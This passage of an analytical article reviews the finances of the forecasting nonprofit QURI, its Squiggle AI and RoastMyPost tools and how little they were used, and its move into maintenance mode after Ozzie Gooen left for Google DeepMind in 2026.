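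SFF's announcement shows $10,000 in brackets next to QURI's total of $62,000. This is probably a speculation grant that QURI had already received and that SFF included in the total, since SFF's full list shows only the $62,000.

### The 2024 return

QURI's own charity took in $91,362 in 2024 and spent $296,388, according to the return on Siviq:

| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Gifts and grants | $86,696 |
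| Sales | $4,540 |
| Credit card rewards | $126 |
| **Revenue** | **$91,362** |
| Contractors and professional fees | $71,952 |
| Information technology | $9,752 |
| "Fiscal Sponsor Fee" | $9,301 |
| Rent and utilities | $4,500 |
| Everything else | $883 |
| **Expenses before the settlement** | **$96,388** |
| Legal settlement | $200,000 |
| **Total expenses** | **$296,388** |

The charity's net assets fell by two thirds, from $303,997 to $98,971. Without the settlement, it would have come within about $5,000 of breaking even.

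SFF's $62,000 is almost certainly not in the revenue, because Tallinn's payment was to go to Rethink Priorities. So the $86,696 must have come from somebody else. The return's redacted list of large donors, which omits names and amounts, seems to have only one entry. Charities generally list anyone who gave $5,000 or more, so a single donor probably gave most of the money.

The return lists no pay for any of QURI's three officers, but Gooen was still drawing a salary from Rethink Priorities.

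If the two engineers cost about $200,000 in 2024, as Gooen expected for 2025, QURI's charity could have paid at most about $81,000 of this, and only if all its spending on contractors and the sponsor's fee went to them. The charity had also paid Rethink Priorities $83,180 in 2023. Even if none of that had been spent by the start of 2024, donors would have had to give the sponsor at least $35,000 more for QURI. The true amount was probably much larger, and public records do not identify the donors.

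Siviq's page on QURI, stored in June 2026, had no return for 2025. This is not a sign of trouble, since a charity with an extension can file as late as mid-November, and Gooen signed the 2024 return on 28 October 2025.

QURI's later staffing gives a rough idea of how the appeal went. Gooen wrote in June 2026 that QURI had been mainly him for the past year. At the rates in the appeal, half a year with two engineers followed by a year with one would cost about $280,000. SFF's grant and the charity's savings come to $161,000, so QURI must have found roughly another $120,000 by June 2026, unless Rethink Priorities was already holding more of its money or costs were lower than planned. This is less than the $200,000 Gooen asked for, and it had to last eighteen months instead of twelve.

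### The later funders

The extra money probably did not come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which lists no grant to QURI in its 2025 or 2026 rounds, though QURI may not have applied. The fund still supported forecasting in 2025, when it recommended $750,000 for Metaculus, almost three times QURI's whole budget.

The Foresight Institute gave Gooen a grant in 2026 through a programme called AI for Science and Epistemics, according to *Ozzie Gooen*, its page about him as a grantee. The grant was for using language models to evaluate documents about strategy and priorities for the long-term future. His main project at the time was the Longterm Wiki, a structured reference work on the organisations and debates in AI safety, meant to help researchers in the field choose what to work on. The page does not include the amount of the grant.

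Less is known about Coefficient Giving's support. Gooen thanked it by its new name in June 2026, but he could have meant a grant it made as Open Philanthropy, any time after it began funding forecasting. The money may also have reached QURI indirectly. Coefficient Giving paid for Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), and QURI collaborated on it.

A grant from Coefficient Giving's last call for proposals is another possibility. Coefficient Giving wanted software that builds forecasting models automatically, which QURI had started to do with Squiggle AI. It planned to give out $8 million to $10 million for proposals that arrived by 6 February 2026. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals, but it expected to fund fewer of them than planned. It closed the fund on 30 March.

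So one of the two main funders Gooen had named in late 2024 no longer had a programme for his field. Whether QURI applied to the last call is not public.

### What people used

A reader of QURI's appeal asked how many people used the tools and whether there were any standout successes. Gooen's best example was the Future Fund's cost-effectiveness model. He also mentioned a few public Squiggle models, including one from the Centre for Effective Altruism that estimated the cost to an organisation of somebody leaving. He said usage was hard to summarise because organisations often build several models at once and then leave them alone for months.

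Gooen wrote that if QURI had only been making an ordinary web application, he would call the results "a minor success" of uncertain cost-effectiveness, given what the team could have done instead. But he thought this was the wrong way to judge the work:

- Squiggle was largely an experiment. A very small team had built a working language, an interactive editor and a set of charts, all of which anyone could reuse.
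- Much of his own time went into working out where forecasting and related research should go. He used the software to test and explain those ideas, and published most of the writing for free.
- He expected AI to write much of the Squiggle code in future. The number of people writing models by hand therefore mattered less than it seemed, and teaching more people to do it would be expensive.

The first two points reasonably describe what QURI did, but they make its success harder to check. Research is useful if other people build on it, and there is little public evidence that people built on QURI's. One small sign is that Coefficient Giving mentioned Squiggle AI in its call for proposals. The third point is a prediction, and Squiggle AI was QURI's first serious attempt to act on it.

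According to QURI's *Introducing Squiggle AI*, even highly skilled experts had struggled with the programming in Squiggle and Guesstimate and often made errors. With Squiggle AI, a user types a question in ordinary English and a language model, originally Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the code:

1. The model writes a first version, using documentation that QURI supplies because language models know little about Squiggle.
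2. The software runs the code and sends any errors back to the model, repeating this until the code works.
3. The model looks for suspicious results and changes the estimates behind them.
4. The model tidies the code and adds explanations.

The user decides how often to repeat steps 3 and 4, or whether to skip them. A complete run took up to three minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.35, which QURI usually paid.

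In one example, a user asks whether to restore Notre-Dame cathedral or give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets. The generated model compares tourism benefits with health benefits. It estimates that $1 billion would produce the equivalent of about 8 million years of healthy life if given to the charity and 9,000 if spent on the cathedral.

QURI had no measure of how accurate such answers were. It warned that the estimates were often far too confident, left out important considerations and could change a lot between runs. One estimate of the social benefits of smoking for a teenager was $500 to $2,000 a year, which QURI called clearly overconfident.

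In the months before the release, only 30 people outside the team had used Squiggle AI, running it 168 times in total. Those runs would have cost less than $60 altogether at QURI's prices. About 20 people had attended QURI's three Squiggle workshops, where they strongly preferred the new tool to writing code by hand. Gooen, who used it more than anyone, reported that building a model now took him 10 to 30 minutes instead of two to three hours, though he had also designed the tool and knew how to correct its mistakes.

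One commenter asked whether Squiggle was still needed, since people could build similar models in Python, a much more widely used language, with a newer kind of interactive notebook. Gooen answered that Squiggle was well suited to this kind of estimate and that young projects such as the notebook often fade. He added that most of the software behind Squiggle AI would work with another language. That makes the software easier to reuse, but it also suggests that the Squiggle language, QURI's main project for several years, was not essential to its most promising use.

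QURI's other new tool, RoastMyPost, came out on 17 December 2025, according to Gooen's list of posts. It splits a blog post or research document into pieces and has language models check them for factual errors, faulty arguments, arithmetic errors and implausible forecasts. It also looks for spelling mistakes and broken links. The service was free, with limits on use, and QURI planned to charge if it became popular.

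QURI's *Announcing RoastMyPost* describes the tool as an experiment with a significant rate of false alarms, and the first users agreed. One found that most of its comments on an article were misunderstandings and almost none warranted a correction. For example, the tool had criticised a claim that the author had quoted in order to reject, and had wrongly stated that there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimps. Other readers were more positive, and one had found it useful in evaluating research.

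Gooen agreed that some of the checks were wrong. He thought a few more web searches could have prevented one of the factual errors, but each search costs money. He expected to spend about a third of the coming year on RoastMyPost and wrote that funding would make this much easier. QURI did not publish any usage figures for RoastMyPost.

### Whether QURI should have been a business

Readers repeatedly asked Gooen why QURI wasn't a company, and the question has some force given how few users it had. Paying customers would have shown that they valued the tools, and their money would have made QURI less dependent on a handful of funders.

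Gooen replied in the comments on QURI's appeal that he had struggled to sell Guesstimate and that the market for such tools was narrow. Causal, which had a similar tool, had taken venture capital, moved towards financial modelling and then been sold. Gooen also thought that two people lacked both the time and the skills to run a profitable business and still serve effective altruists. A company might commit itself to one narrow product just as AI was changing what such tools could do.

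Gooen added two more personal reasons in June 2026. He wrote that he might have found a company more promising with a cofounder who could handle the business side, and that he was more motivated to help nonprofits than to sell software to large firms. By then he was also unsure that Squiggle offered enough to support a large company, especially as language models became more powerful.

These are good reasons to think a business would have failed, or would have stopped serving the people QURI wanted to help. They are weaker reasons for donors to pay for the tools, because a narrow market can also mean that few people need them. Still, becoming a company would also have made it harder for QURI to win grants. In its last call for proposals, Coefficient Giving accepted companies but held them to a higher standard than nonprofits.

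### Maintenance mode

Gooen announced on 19 June 2026 that QURI would stop developing new software and doing new research. He would start work on AI safety at Google DeepMind the following week. He had recently felt limited by how much QURI could spend on computing, and had become more concerned that very powerful AI might arrive soon. He decided that the job had a higher expected value for him than continuing QURI, and thought he was unlikely ever to return full time.

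Only the limit on computing is directly about money, and Gooen did not write that QURI had run out of funds. But in the comments he called fundraising "definitely not trivial", though QURI had mostly asked for much less than $1 million, one year at a time. Most effective altruist funders had turned to technical AI safety or biological risks, and the Future Fund and the Forecasting Fund had both closed fairly quickly. He thought new money from people at Anthropic might change this, but had not seen it happen yet.

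The tools have different futures:

| Tool | Plan from June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost | QURI pays for hosting, installs security updates and reviews outside contributions when it can |
| Foretold and Metaforecast | QURI closes them formally; neither had worked for some time |

Gooen stayed on as president of the board, and QURI had a couple of part-time contractors and no full-time staff. He wrote that QURI had enough committed funding for at least four years of servers, software upkeep, legal work and bookkeeping, and that he expected these costs to fall. He did not name the source of the money, but the claim is plausible, since QURI's charity spent $9,752 on information technology in 2024. Four years at that rate would cost about $39,000.

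Dawn Drescher, who was trying to return to AI safety grantmaking, offered in the comments to take over QURI and turn it into an incubator for new projects, at a cost of about $1 million over two years. Gooen was willing to talk but doubted that the money would be easy to raise. He also thought there was little to take over, because QURI had a simple brand and a small community that knew its history, but no staff and not much intellectual property. Two days later he published a collection of his old drafts and notes, some from as early as 2017, for anyone who wanted to use them.
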